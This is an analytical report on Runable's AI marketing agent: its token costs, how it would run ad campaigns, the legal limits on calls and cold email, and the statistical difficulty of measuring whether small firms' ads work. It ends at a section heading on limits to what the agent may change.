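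There are several reasons to expect high churn at Runable. Many of its customers came for a website or a slide deck, and a cleaning company, for example, may need a new website only once every few years. Runable does not let customers pause a subscription, so an owner who has no work for the agent for a few months has to downgrade, cancel or keep paying for an unused plan. By August, the free plan had also become a good enough alternative for customers who canceled. Findstack advised readers to start with it and judged Pro hard to justify for occasional use.

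Some features can encourage customers to keep paying after their website is finished. Findstack lists a hosted database, analytics and Stripe payments among the things that Pro adds to the free plan, so a fitness studio that takes bookings through its Runable site has a reason to keep its subscription even in months when it doesn't use the agent. Advertising could be a stronger reason, because a business always needs new customers. If Runable's agent can find them, owners will need it every month, which may be the best commercial argument for the company's change of direction.

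### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Runable's costs depend on the price of a token and the number of tokens each job uses. Token prices for small models have fallen sharply. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released on 7 October 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 5.5*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), so customers of either company now have a cheap small model.

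The real reduction is a little smaller because the new model divides text into shorter pieces. Willison found that the same long prompt used around 1.25 times as many tokens as before. Allowing for that, the answer to the website visitor costs Runable about $0.0007 instead of $0.0055. If Runable still charged six credits at the spring price, its gross margin would rise from 8% to 89%. But if it kept its old formula, it would charge the owner one credit and make about $0.0003, less than the $0.0005 it made before, though its percentage margin would be higher.

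Larger models have become cheaper too. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $15 and $75 for the older Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58, or $0.43 with caching. One such session a day costs about $13 a month with caching, which fits within a $20 subscription. At Opus 4.1 prices, the same tokens without caching would have cost over $56 a month. An agent that does an hour of difficult work every day for a two-person firm would have lost money at $20 a month on the older model, but is now just about affordable.

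The number of tokens per job has grown at the same time. Lazarus (2026) reported in *A former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future*, a June article in Fortune, that agents use 50 to 500 times as many tokens as simple chat, and that large companies' AI bills had tripled even though the price per token had fallen. The article is about Sail Research, a company that sells inference for agents, whose co-founder Neil Movva said that prices had been flat or rising for six months. Movva's company benefits if customers worry about inference costs, and the October price of Haiku has since made his remark out of date, but agents do use many more tokens than chat because they keep rereading their records.

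If the price per token falls by a share *d* and a job takes *m* times as many tokens, its cost is multiplied by (1 − *d*) × *m*. The job gets cheaper only if *m* is less than 1/(1 − *d*). The break-even point is twice as many tokens for a 50% price cut, four times as many for a 75% cut, and ten times as many for a 90% cut. Haiku 5.5's shorter tokens reduce the last figure to eight.

The lower price does not offset the extra tokens needed to move from chat to agents. Even at the low end of Lazarus's range, a job that takes 50 times as many tokens costs about six times as much on Haiku 5.5 as the simple chat did on Haiku 4.5. But Runable already sells an agent, so its margin depends on whether each job will now take more than eight times as many tokens as the same agent used a year ago.

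Turning up a model's effort setting can easily cancel the whole price cut. Models can use tokens to reason before they answer, and developers choose how much effort they make. When Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting and 3.38 cents at the highest, about 36 times as much. At the highest setting, the model produced more than 67,000 tokens. Runable can decide whether a routine campaign check needs a higher setting.

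The saving is also smaller for long prompts. Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much, which is still half the price of its predecessor. A prompt of 99,000 tokens therefore costs about one cent to read, while one of 101,000 costs about five. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, reported that about 90% of earlier requests were below that threshold and that the overall saving was about 75%. If both figures are right, the longest tenth of requests must have made up at least a quarter of the old bill. An agent's requests are likely to be among them unless someone trims its record.

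Suppose a daily campaign check uses 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Each check cost $0.06 on Haiku 4.5, or $1.80 a month, and costs $0.0075 on Haiku 5.5, or about 23 cents a month. Runable can keep the difference, or have the agent check the campaign eight times a day for the original $1.80 a month. The owner might value closer supervision more than a cheaper plan, but it raises Runable's margin only if it leads the owner to pay extra or stay longer.

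Rivals can buy the same cheap tokens, so Runable may have to pass much of the saving on to customers. It had already cut the price of 25,000 monthly credits from $25 to $20 by August, before Haiku 5.5 came out.

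## How an agent advertises and contacts customers

Runable's agent looks for customers by buying advertisements on ChatGPT, Meta, Google, LinkedIn and TikTok. It also publishes social media posts, sends direct messages, emails strangers, and makes voice calls, which Pulse 2.0 says go through a real phone number. SiliconANGLE says the agent also does search engine optimization, to move a site up the search results, and answer engine optimization, to get a business into chatbots' answers.

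### What Runable had documented

The table pairs each announced function with the closest one in Runable's list of built-in skills and its other guides from March to June 2026.

| Announced in August | Nearest documented function |
|---|---|
| Paid advertising on five platforms | No built-in skill |
| Social media posts | A skill that makes carousels, which are sets of images to swipe through |
| Cold email | Booking confirmations and similar messages from a website; a Gmail connector in the earlier workflow product |
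| Direct messages to customers | A link that lets the owner message the agent |
| Voice calls | A voice agent for visitors to a website |
| Search engine optimization | Settings for a site's title, description and visibility |
| Answer engine optimization | Machine-readable labels, if the owner asks the agent to add them in code |

Runable's messaging feature, RunClaw, lets an owner give the agent instructions from Telegram, Slack or Discord, but it isn't for messaging customers. The search settings are useful but basic. According to Runable's May instructions, the owner could edit the title and description that appear in search results and choose whether search engines could list the site.

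An owner who relied on those pages could not have found out how the agent handles an advertising budget. The advertising functions may still have existed in August, since software companies often write instructions after a launch.

Araveti, the adviser to Susquehanna who mentioned a budget set by the owner, did not explain what enforces it. A limit written only in the model's instructions could fail if the model misinterpreted it, while one enforced by separate software would still hold. Adwave, a rival that also advertises for small firms without asking them to open ad accounts, has customers prepay into a wallet, starting at $30 a day. Adwave says the owner approves the plan and campaigns pause when the wallet is empty.

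Adobe has a similar safeguard for outreach. Under the procedure in Adobe's *Outbound Workflows*, a person reviews and approves the proposed recipient and the AI-written emails before any contact begins. The software also warns the reviewer if a colleague is already in touch with that recipient.

Owners don't need an advertising account, so the ads presumably run through one that Runable controls. This saves owners from filling out billing and identity forms. But the campaign's history may stay with Runable, and an owner who leaves might have to start again. The plugin in Anthropic's *Adspirer Ads Agent* avoids that problem by connecting Claude to the owner's Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn accounts.

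### A plumber's $600 campaign

ChatGPT is the newest of Runable's five platforms. OpenAI started selling ads there in 2026 to large brands such as Ford and Target, and now also wants car washes and dry cleaners as advertisers, according to Gehan's *OpenAI Targets Smaller Advertisers With New ChatGPT Ads*.

Advertisers on ChatGPT work with campaigns, ad groups and ads. A campaign has an objective, a budget, dates and locations. Each ad group inside it holds related ads, which ChatGPT users see, and a description of when those ads are relevant.

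Suppose a plumber in Columbus, Ohio, asks an agent to spend $600 over the next month to get more water-heater jobs. The agent first has to choose an advertising platform, and here it puts all the money into ChatGPT ads.

It then chooses one of the three objectives listed in OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*, which are views, clicks and conversions. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a booking. The plumber pays for every 1,000 times the ad appears if the objective is views, and for each click if it is clicks. If the objective is conversions, OpenAI looks for people likely to book but still charges for views or clicks, so the plumber could spend the whole $600 without getting a booking. The agent chooses clicks because somebody with no hot water may well phone instead of filling in a form, and the website would not record the call.

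The agent must specify the payment type in its request. Otherwise, OpenAI's software creates a campaign billed by views, according to OpenAI's developer page *Campaigns*. Nobody can change the type later, so the agent would have to create a new campaign to switch.

The budget can be daily or for the whole campaign. The minimum daily budget in the United States is $25, which would use up $600 in 24 days. OpenAI can also spend twice the daily budget in one day, as long as the week's total stays within seven times the daily figure. The agent therefore sets a total of $600 for the campaign. The developer interface takes amounts in millionths of a dollar, so the agent has to enter 600,000,000, and one extra zero would authorize $6,000.

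The agent also sets the plumber's campaign location to Columbus. A campaign with no location runs everywhere the account is allowed to advertise, so the plumber could pay for clicks from Seattle that have no chance of leading to a job.

The agent could also use the plumber's list of 400 past customers to exclude them from the ads. It cannot target them, because OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users for that. Excluding them makes sense if they already have the plumber's number and would call anyway, but it would be a mistake if most of them had forgotten the plumber.

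Next, the agent creates an ad group for water heaters and writes a context hint, a description that helps OpenAI's systems determine when an ad is relevant. The hint might describe people in Columbus whose water heater has failed. The agent sets the most it will pay for a click, say $12. It then writes the ad, picks an image and links to the plumber's page about water heaters rather than the home page. Before promising same-day replacement, it has to ask whether the plumber can do that.

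OpenAI's software will accept a wrong location or a mistaken $6,000 budget as long as the format is right. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists such "confident mistakes" among the difficulties of trusting an agent with advertising. To guard against them, the agent can create the campaign paused, show the plumber the budget, location and wording, and activate it only after the plumber agrees.

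OpenAI reviews the ad before it can appear. Later, someone in Columbus asks ChatGPT why the shower has gone cold. The system rates the plumber's ad as relevant, and the ad wins the space. When the person clicks on it, the plumber pays for one visit to the website.

### How an auction sets the price

The price of that visit depends on who else wanted the space, because platforms usually hold an automatic auction each time they have room for an ad. Many advertisers pay only for clicks, so the platform considers how likely each ad is to be clicked as well as the bids.

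Suppose the plumber bids $12 a click and the platform expects 0.5% of viewers to click. Showing the ad once is worth up to $12 × 0.005, or 6 cents, to the platform. A rival bids $15, but the platform expects only 0.25% of viewers to click its dull ad. Showing that ad once is worth up to 3.75 cents, so the plumber wins despite the lower bid.

In the classic version of this auction, which Google's search advertising broadly follows, the winner pays just enough to beat the next advertiser. If that rival bids *b* with a click rate of *r*, and the winner's click rate is *q*, the winner pays *b* × *r* / *q* per click. Here that is 3.75 cents divided by 0.005, or $7.50, so $600 buys 80 clicks. Platforms vary the formula, and Meta, for example, adds a score for ad quality.

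A more attractive ad lowers the price per click, because *q* is at the bottom of the fraction. If the plumber's click rate rose to 0.75%, each click would cost $5. So an agent that writes better ads can save money even if it has no bidding strategy.

### What the platforms already automate

Google and Meta already automate much of the advertising work that a small firm might expect from an outside agent. In Google's Performance Max, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, and some text and images. Google then decides how much to bid, who sees the ads, which text and images to combine, and how to divide the budget among search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and its other ad spaces. With Advantage+, Meta similarly chooses the audience, divides the budget, and decides where ads appear on Facebook and Instagram. Both companies also offer AI tools that write text and alter images.

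Advertisers have wanted some of this control back. In August 2026, the trade site Search Engine Land reported that Google was testing a way for Performance Max customers to prioritize particular channels. An agent could use such controls on behalf of an owner who doesn't know they exist.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads* lists a plugin that lets ChatGPT or the company's coding agent, Codex, create and manage ads on OpenAI's own platform. With an advertising account, the plumber could use the plugin instead of an outside agent to set up the campaign.

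An outside agent can still move money between Google and Meta, but this is more useful to a firm with a large budget than to most of Runable's customers. The plumber's $600, split evenly across five platforms at $7.50 a click, buys 16 clicks on each. If 5% of visitors call, that is less than one call per platform, too few to tell which one works. A small budget is also hard to split on Adwave, which offers Google Search from about $67 a day and TikTok from about $91, so $600 would cover nearly nine days of Google Search or six and a half of TikTok.

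An outside agent is more useful for choosing the offer than for writing headlines, which Google can generate. The offer depends on details such as whether a plumber can promise a fixed price or come on a Sunday. An agent that already stores information about the business could ask the plumber once and use the answer in every ad.

Fixing the landing page, which people reach after clicking an ad, may be worth even more. With 80 clicks and a 5% call rate, the plumber gets four calls at $150 each. If a clearer page with a visible phone number doubled the rate to 10%, each call would cost $75. Runable has an advantage here over a tool that only manages advertising accounts, because its agent may have built the page and can edit the code. This is the best practical reason to combine website building and advertising in one product.

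### Experiments on AI-made advertisements

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant large experiment, which took place at Meta. It compared two models that suggest ad wording to advertisers. One had learned to imitate good ads. The other, AdLlama, was further trained with rewards for text likely to attract clicks, based on results from past Facebook ads. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 35,000 advertisers to one of the models for ten weeks, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions in that time. The share of ad views that led to a click was 6.7% higher with AdLlama.

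That is a relative increase, so a rate of 0.5% would rise to about 0.53%. In the auction above, the increase would lower the plumber's price per click from $7.50 to about $7.03, and the $600 would buy about five more clicks. If 5% of clicks lead to a call, five clicks bring a quarter of a call on average. One plumber would not notice a gain of this size, but it is worth a great deal to Meta across thousands of advertisers.

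The platforms also have an advantage over Runable. AdLlama improved because Meta could train it on the results of a huge number of ads, and Runable would need its own record of campaigns to do the same. Both groups in the experiment used AI, so the 6.7% is the benefit of better training, not of replacing a human writer.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) comes closer to that second comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 2,310 people to make ads for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The teams produced about 11,000 ads, and the researchers tested some of them online, where those ads appeared about 5 million times. People working with AI made at least 50% more ads each and wrote better text, while the all-human teams produced better images. Overall, the two groups' ads performed about equally well.

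For a two-person business, ads of equal quality for less work would be a good result. The owner would not hire an advertising agency for a $600 campaign, so the realistic alternative to the agent's ad is one the owner writes after work, or no ad at all. But a think tank's ads are a poor guide to ads for an emergency plumber, and the participants in this experiment worked with the AI on every ad, whereas business owners using Runable would do much less.

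Both experiments support the claim that AI can write competent ads, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can run a campaign. Neither had an agent choose the budget, locations and platform as well as the words. A higher click rate can also be misleading, because an ad that wrongly promises free water heaters would get many clicks.

### Getting into a chatbot's answer

A business can also try to appear in the answer itself. When somebody asks a chatbot for a plumber, the software may search the web and pass several pages to the model, which writes a reply with links. Answer engine optimization means changing what is on the web so that the model is more likely to find a business, interpret its information correctly and mention it. When OpenAI announced ads on ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence answers, so buying them is not supposed to help.

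Part of the work is technical and overlaps with search engine optimization. The tool described in Replit's *SEO Agent* checks whether search engines and AI companies' software can read a site, whether each page has a proper title, and whether the code contains structured data. Structured data are machine-readable labels that can mark one piece of text as a phone number and another as opening hours. In May, Runable's agent could add these labels if an owner asked.

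Cadwallader, of the answer-optimization company Profound, told Fortune (2025) that brands were producing, for bots, highly structured content that people "would probably find boring". Profound sells tools for this, so its enthusiasm for the practice is weak evidence.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues ran the best-known test in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). They collected 10,000 questions, gave a language model the top web pages for each, and had it write an answer with citations. Then they rewrote one page in various ways and measured how much more of the answer came from it. Adding quotations, statistics and references worked best, raising their measure of visibility by up to about 40%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, did little or nothing.

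This is decent evidence that wording affects which sources a model uses, but the researchers measured space in an answer, not visits or sales. They also changed one page while its competitors stayed the same. If five plumbers compete for space in an answer and all add statistics, their average share is still one fifth.

The test also gave the model the page, skipping what is hardest for a small firm, getting a chatbot to find its site. A chatbot may never retrieve a new plumber's site, and might rely instead on directories and customer reviews, which the plumber can't change by rewriting the site. The cheap technical fixes are worth making, but an owner should be reluctant to pay every month for answer engine optimization without evidence that it brings in customers.

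Larger companies have a better reason to pay, because they have more pages and more people who must agree to a change. Gradial's agents find where a brand is missing from AI answers, draft new text and send it through the client's approval process, according to Axios' *Gradial raises $65M for agentic marketing*. A manager at T-Mobile, one of its clients, said Gradial had cut the time it takes to carry out marketing campaigns by 80% to 90%. A two-person firm with no approval process would not save that staff time.

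### Automated calls and the law

Calls carry the greatest legal risk of anything in Runable's announcement. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally prohibits using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call mobile phones and homes without prior consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and its rules require written consent for marketing calls. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so defendants can now dispute that reading, but the Act itself still requires consent.

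A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that amount if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. If an agent called 200 strangers on their mobile phones, the plumber, who had planned to spend $600, could face claims of $100,000, or $300,000 if a court tripled the damages. The consent rule for artificial voices does not cover ordinary business landlines, but many small-business owners use a mobile phone for work.

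The United Kingdom is stricter about calls to businesses. Its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations require callers to get consent specifically for automated marketing calls, from both individuals and companies. The rule covers systems that dial a series of numbers and play sounds other than live speech, which appears to include AI voice agents that call a list of numbers.

An agent faces much less legal risk on the phone when the customer calls first. The American consent rule covers calls a business makes, so an agent that answers the plumber's phone during a job does not need the same permission. It can also ask callers whether they agree to later marketing calls and keep a record of the answer, although a spoken yes may not meet the FCC's requirement for written consent.

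### Cold email and direct messages

American law is much more permissive about email. Under the CAN-SPAM Act, a business can email strangers without their permission, including people at other companies. Each message must have an accurate sender and subject line, make clear that it is an advertisement, include a postal address, and offer a way to opt out. When a recipient opts out, the business has ten business days to stop emailing them. Penalties can exceed $50,000 for each email that breaks the rules.

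An agent can follow these rules easily if ordinary software adds the address and checks every recipient against a list of people who have opted out. That list should be kept outside the sandbox, because rolling back the sandbox could erase the latest opt-outs.

In the United Kingdom, a business can send cold marketing email to a limited company without consent. It generally needs consent to email individuals, including sole traders, unless they are existing customers who had a chance to refuse. An agent writing to 200 British cleaning businesses would therefore have to find out which were limited companies before sending anything. The data regulator applies the same rules to direct messages on social media. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

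Even a legal message can break a platform's rules. A 2024 copy of *Talk legal to me*, the terms of the marketing software company HubSpot, bans spam in both bulk emails and commercial emails to one person. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to use unauthorized bots to send messages. A business that ignores such terms can lose its account, which would harm some consultants more than a fine.

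### Who is liable for the agent's mistakes

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued or fined, so the obvious target is the business whose services it promotes. Under CAN-SPAM, a company remains responsible when it pays somebody else to send its email, and the sender can also be liable. The British regulations apply both to whoever sends a message and to whoever instigates it. American courts can hold a business responsible for illegal calls that another company makes as its legal agent.

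Runable could be liable too. A phone company that only carries a call usually is not, but Runable's software may find the number to call, write the script and place the call from a number Runable supplies. The more of this work the software does, the harder it is for Runable to argue that the owner made the call, so the company's promise to do all the work for the owner increases its legal risk.

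Software companies try to limit this risk by contract. Runtime, an unrelated company with a similar name, tells customers in its terms that actions an agent takes through connected systems are "taken on your behalf". Such a clause can help decide whether the software company or its customer ultimately pays, but it does not stop a regulator, or a stranger who received the call, from pursuing either one.

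Runable's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in February 2026, covers the names, payments and activity of people who use its services, but does not mention people whose names and numbers an agent might collect to contact them. In the United Kingdom, those people have a right to know who holds their data and to object to its use for marketing, so both Runable and the business owner need a way to answer when someone asks where the agent found their number.

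## Measuring a campaign and letting the agent change it

Runable wants its agent to start fixing campaigns on its own, but those fixes depend on the deeper measurement the company also plans. To improve a campaign, an agent needs a number to raise or lower, such as the cost of each new customer. If that number is wrong, the agent will move the owner's money to the wrong place without being asked.

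Some repairs need very little measurement. An ad may link to a deleted page or run in the wrong city, or a booking form may have stopped recording bookings. Ordinary software can detect these faults, and an agent can fix or report them on its first day. Adspirer suggests having its agent watch for broken conversion tracking. Deciding whether to move $200 from Google to Instagram is much harder, because it depends on how many customers each has brought in.

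### Attribution and incremental effect

Advertising platforms count customers by attribution, a rule that assigns a conversion to an ad the customer saw or clicked. One common rule credits a purchase to the last ad the customer clicked, if the click came within the previous seven days. The incremental effect of advertising is the number of conversions that would not have happened without it.

Suppose a cleaning company spends $600 on 300 clicks, and six of the people who clicked become customers. If all six are attributed to the ad, each customer cost $100. But three of the six had already heard of the company from a neighbor, searched for it, and clicked on the ad because it was at the top of the page. They would have come anyway, so the $600 bought three customers at $200 each. If a new customer is worth $150 in profit before advertising, the campaign appears to have made $300 but actually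 lost $150.

Attribution can also miss customers, such as someone who sees the ad, doesn't click, and phones a month later. If a business advertises on several platforms, the same customer can be counted twice. Someone who clicks a ChatGPT ad on Monday and a Google ad on Thursday, then books on Friday, may appear in both companies' reports. OpenAI lets advertisers connect Google Analytics and compare the two sets of attribution results. The comparison can reveal a disagreement, but not whether the customer would have booked without seeing either ad.

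A randomized experiment can measure the incremental effect of ads. The advertiser withholds its ads from a randomly chosen group of people or places and compares that group's sales with everyone else's. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that the experiment also has the advantage of comparing total sales, so the advertiser doesn't credit an ad for merely moving a purchase from one channel to another.

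### What happened when eBay stopped advertising

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which took place at eBay in 2012. The company first stopped buying ads on searches for the word "eBay" on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but continued buying them on Google for comparison. It kept 99.5% of the clicks, because people used the free link to eBay in the ordinary results.

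The larger test covered every other search, such as one for a used guitar. eBay stopped these Google ads for 60 days in 68 metropolitan areas, about 30% of the United States, and continued them elsewhere. In the areas without ads, sales attributed to advertising fell by more than 72%, but total sales hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the ads had added 0.66% to sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

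They then compared the experiment's result with the kind of estimate an analyst might make from past spending and sales. That estimate put the return on investment at over 4,100%, or over 1,400% after allowing for location and date. The experiment found a return of −63%, a loss of 63 cents for every dollar eBay spent. The estimates from past data were so high because eBay paid for each click. When more people wanted to buy something, more of them clicked, so eBay's spending rose along with its sales.

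eBay's ads brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year. They had no significant effect on frequent buyers, who accounted for most of the ad spending. Nearly everyone who sees an ad for a new two-person cleaning company has never bought from it, like eBay's new users, so eBay's loss is poor evidence that a small firm's ads will fail.

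Attributed cost per customer is the wrong target to give an agent, because the conversions with the lowest attributed cost come from people who were already looking for the company by name. An agent told to reduce that cost will tend to spend more on people who need no persuading.

### How far attribution is wrong on Facebook

Meta offers advertisers a randomized test, called a lift test, at no extra cost. Meta assigns people in the target audience to a test group or a control group, and the advertiser's ad enters the auction for both. When the ad wins the auction for someone in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up's ad instead, so that person sees what they would have seen without the campaign.

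In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 of these experiments to test whether analysts could measure an ad's effect without the control group. They compared people who had seen an ad with similar people who had not, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, which is more than Runable could hope to have. In the median experiment, ads raised purchases and other late-stage actions by 5%, but the estimates from two statistical methods were 24% and 64%. For early actions such as viewing a page, the true increase was 29% and the estimates were 83% and 173%.

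*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), a smaller study of 15 Facebook experiments, reported a similar result. In half of the experiments, estimates made without the control group were off by a factor of three. This happened because Facebook chooses who sees an ad partly by predicting who will buy, so people who see the ad already differ from people who don't.

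More recent work is more favorable to attribution. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) examined 2,226 results from 998 Meta experiments. On average, about 69% of the conversions that the seven-day last-click rule credited to ads were incremental. In travel it was about half, as in the cleaning company's case. Moakler works for Meta, but the finding that attribution exaggerates the effect of Meta's ads does not favor the company.

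The last-click rule overstated conversions but ranked campaigns in nearly the right order. An advertiser who used it to decide whether a campaign had succeeded would have contradicted the experiment's result in only 12% to 20% of cases. Last-click attribution may therefore be good enough for choosing between two Instagram campaigns.

It is less suitable for dividing money among competing platforms, which is the choice that is supposed to set Runable apart. Gordon and colleagues warn that last-click figures may be a much noisier guide to search ads, because people who search already intend to buy. If attribution exaggerates Google's results more than Instagram's, an agent that compares the two will give Google too much of the budget.

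### Six customers are too few

Even if credit were assigned perfectly, the cleaning company would have only six customers to count, and that number varies by chance from month to month. A count of six is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an underlying average of about 2 to 13 customers a month, or a cost of roughly $46 to $273 per customer. If only three customers come the next month, neither the owner nor the agent can tell whether the campaign has become worse.

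Comparing two versions of an ad takes even more data. If *p* and *q* are the shares of clicks that become customers, the number of clicks needed for each version is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of finding a difference when the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table applies the formula at $2 a click.

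| Difference to detect | Clicks per version | Total cost | Time at $600 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 3% become customers | 3,800 | $15,300 | 25 months |
| 2% or 4% become customers | 1,140 | $4,600 | 8 months |
| 10% or 15% send an enquiry | 680 | $2,700 | 5 months |

A change that raises the conversion rate from 2% to 3% would bring the company 50% more customers, but it would take more than two years to confirm. By then the prices, the season and probably the ad would have changed. Enquiries are more common than sales, so the company could measure a change in them sooner, but the result would be less useful.

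The incremental effect is even harder to measure when a business already has customers. Suppose an established cleaning company gets 10 new customers in an average month without ads and 13 with them. To detect that difference with the same reliability, it would have to advertise for about 20 months and stop for another 20. Small firms can therefore measure the effect of advertising only when it is large. For example, if a new company averages one customer a month and gets six after it starts advertising, chance would produce a jump that large less than once in a thousand months.

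Large advertisers have the same trouble. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments in which big American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on ads. The median range of uncertainty for return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed to break even might have lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

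*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, a 2013 draft, uses figures from a typical retail campaign to show why these returns are hard to measure. The ads cost 14 cents per person and had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a healthy 25% return. But individual sales had a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. In an experiment with 100,000 people in each group, chance alone would commonly shift the difference between the groups by about 34 cents, almost as much as the effect. The experiment would fail to detect this effect 74% of the time. With a million people in each group, it would usually detect it.

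Lewis and Rao say their results do not necessarily apply to small firms or new products, and the new cleaning company shows why. But no local business can put a million people in each group.

### Pooling many customers' results

Runable could learn from many customers at once. If 1,000 cleaning companies each bought 300 clicks a month, they would together get 10,000 clicks a day, enough to tell 2% from 3% in less than a day. The established company's 40-month test would take two months if 20 similar firms shared it, each advertising for one month and stopping for the other. Pooling data this way is the best answer to the small-sample problem, and a company with many small customers is well placed to do it.

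Each of those 20 firms would have to give up a month of advertising so that the group can learn something, and some of them may be competitors. The result would also be an average, so a headline that works for most cleaning companies could still be wrong for one that only cleans offices.

Gordon and colleagues tested a more ambitious kind of pooling in their PIE paper. They trained a model on experiments to predict the incremental effect of campaigns that had no control group, using features such as budget, audience and attributed conversions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every campaign, the model scored 0.88 and last-click attribution scored 0.19. Amazon's advertising business uses a version of the method, and Meta has developed something similar.

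The score fell to 0.72 for advertisers that were not in the model's training data, and to 0.37 when the model was trained on only 50 experimental results. Small advertisers were the hardest to predict from other firms' results. A model trained only on medium and large advertisers scored 0.30 for small ones, compared with about 0.86 for a model trained on small ones. Both figures are rough because there were only 55 results from small advertisers, but they suggest that Runable could not rely on big companies' experiments and would need its own. Even the small advertisers' experiments had at least a million people in the test group.

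The model also went out of date. When Gordon and colleagues used 2019 campaigns to predict those of early 2020, the score was 0.60, compared with 0.81 when they trained on campaigns from 2020. Runable would have to keep running experiments as long as it relied on the predictions.

*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* proposes to make that routine. Whenever a business sends a platform a list of people to advertise to, software would randomly leave some out, so every campaign would add to the evidence. This would work better for a retailer with a large mailing list than for a plumber with 400 past customers.

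Privacy rules also make small firms' campaigns harder to measure. Platforms may hide some conversions, add random noise to their reports, or suppress results for small groups. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) warns that a single estimate can then be too optimistic, and recommends claiming only what the available data can support. An agent that followed this advice would often have to tell the owner that it didn't know whether a campaign had worked.

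### How an agent could choose a change

The simplest method is a fixed rule. By default, Optimizely's *Google Ads Account Auditor agent* flags $50 of spending with no conversions as waste. At $2 a click, $50 buys 25 clicks. If 2% of clicks lead to a sale, a sound ad has a 60% chance of producing no sales from those clicks, so the rule would flag it more often than not. To reduce false alarms to 5%, the limit would need to be about $300, or half the cleaning company's monthly budget. Users can change the $50 limit, and Optimizely advises raising it for accounts that spend a lot. An account with a low conversion rate also needs a higher limit, even if it spends little.

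Rules like these can also make useless changes look effective. A campaign that averages six customers a month will bring in three or fewer about one month in seven. If the agent rewrites the ad after each of those months, the following month will bring in more than three customers about 85% of the time, even when the new wording makes no difference. The owner sees the numbers recover after a rewrite and reasonably concludes that the agent is worth its fee.

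A split test avoids that mistake by showing the old and new versions to randomly chosen people over the same period. It needs the thousands of clicks in the table, though, and checking the results too often makes a false result more likely. If the agent checks ten times during the test and stops as soon as the result passes the 5% standard, it will announce a false winner about 19% of the time. Lewis and Rao add that when a test is too small, the results that do pass the standard exaggerate the effect.

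The platform can also skew the results. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examines split tests in which Meta shows the two versions to different kinds of people. If one version of a gym's ad goes mainly to students and the other to retired people, the winner may have done better because of its audience. An agent that reused the winning wording in an ad for everyone might not get the same result.

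The third method gradually moves money to whichever version is doing better. After each batch of clicks, the software estimates how likely each version is to be the best and divides the next batch in proportion. Suppose two versions have had 150 clicks each, and the first has brought in four customers while the second has brought in two. The first has roughly a 77% chance of being better, so it gets about 77% of the next clicks. This is more cautious than declaring a winner, and the software can recover from a mistake because the weaker version still gets some clicks.

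The agent cannot get more information from the results than they contain. If the two versions are equally good, six customers will split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time. The agent would then shift money back and forth for months in response to chance. That does little harm when the versions are equal, but the owner should not pay extra for it.

All three methods fail if the target is poor, and more data makes things worse by increasing the agent's confidence in the wrong choice. Suppose one ad offers a free quote and gets 30 enquiries for $300, one of which becomes a job. Another ad states the price and gets 10 enquiries for $300, five of which become jobs. The first ad costs $10 per enquiry and $300 per job, while the second costs $30 per enquiry and $60 per job. An agent told to find cheap enquiries will put all the money into the first ad.

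*74% of marketers can't track if AI agent leads become sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 451 American marketers by Invoca, which sells call-tracking software. Only 19% of those using AI agents sent data on whether leads became sales back to the advertising platforms. Invoca benefits from making this problem look large, but without that data a platform's bidding software can only optimise for more enquiries, whether or not they turn into sales.

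When Runable's agent has built the website and connected Stripe, it could in principle follow a customer from the click to the payment and use paid bookings as the target. That would improve measurement and be much cheaper than experiments. It would still miss jobs that people arrange by phone and pay for in cash, and it wouldn't show which customers would have come anyway.

### Limits on what the agent may change

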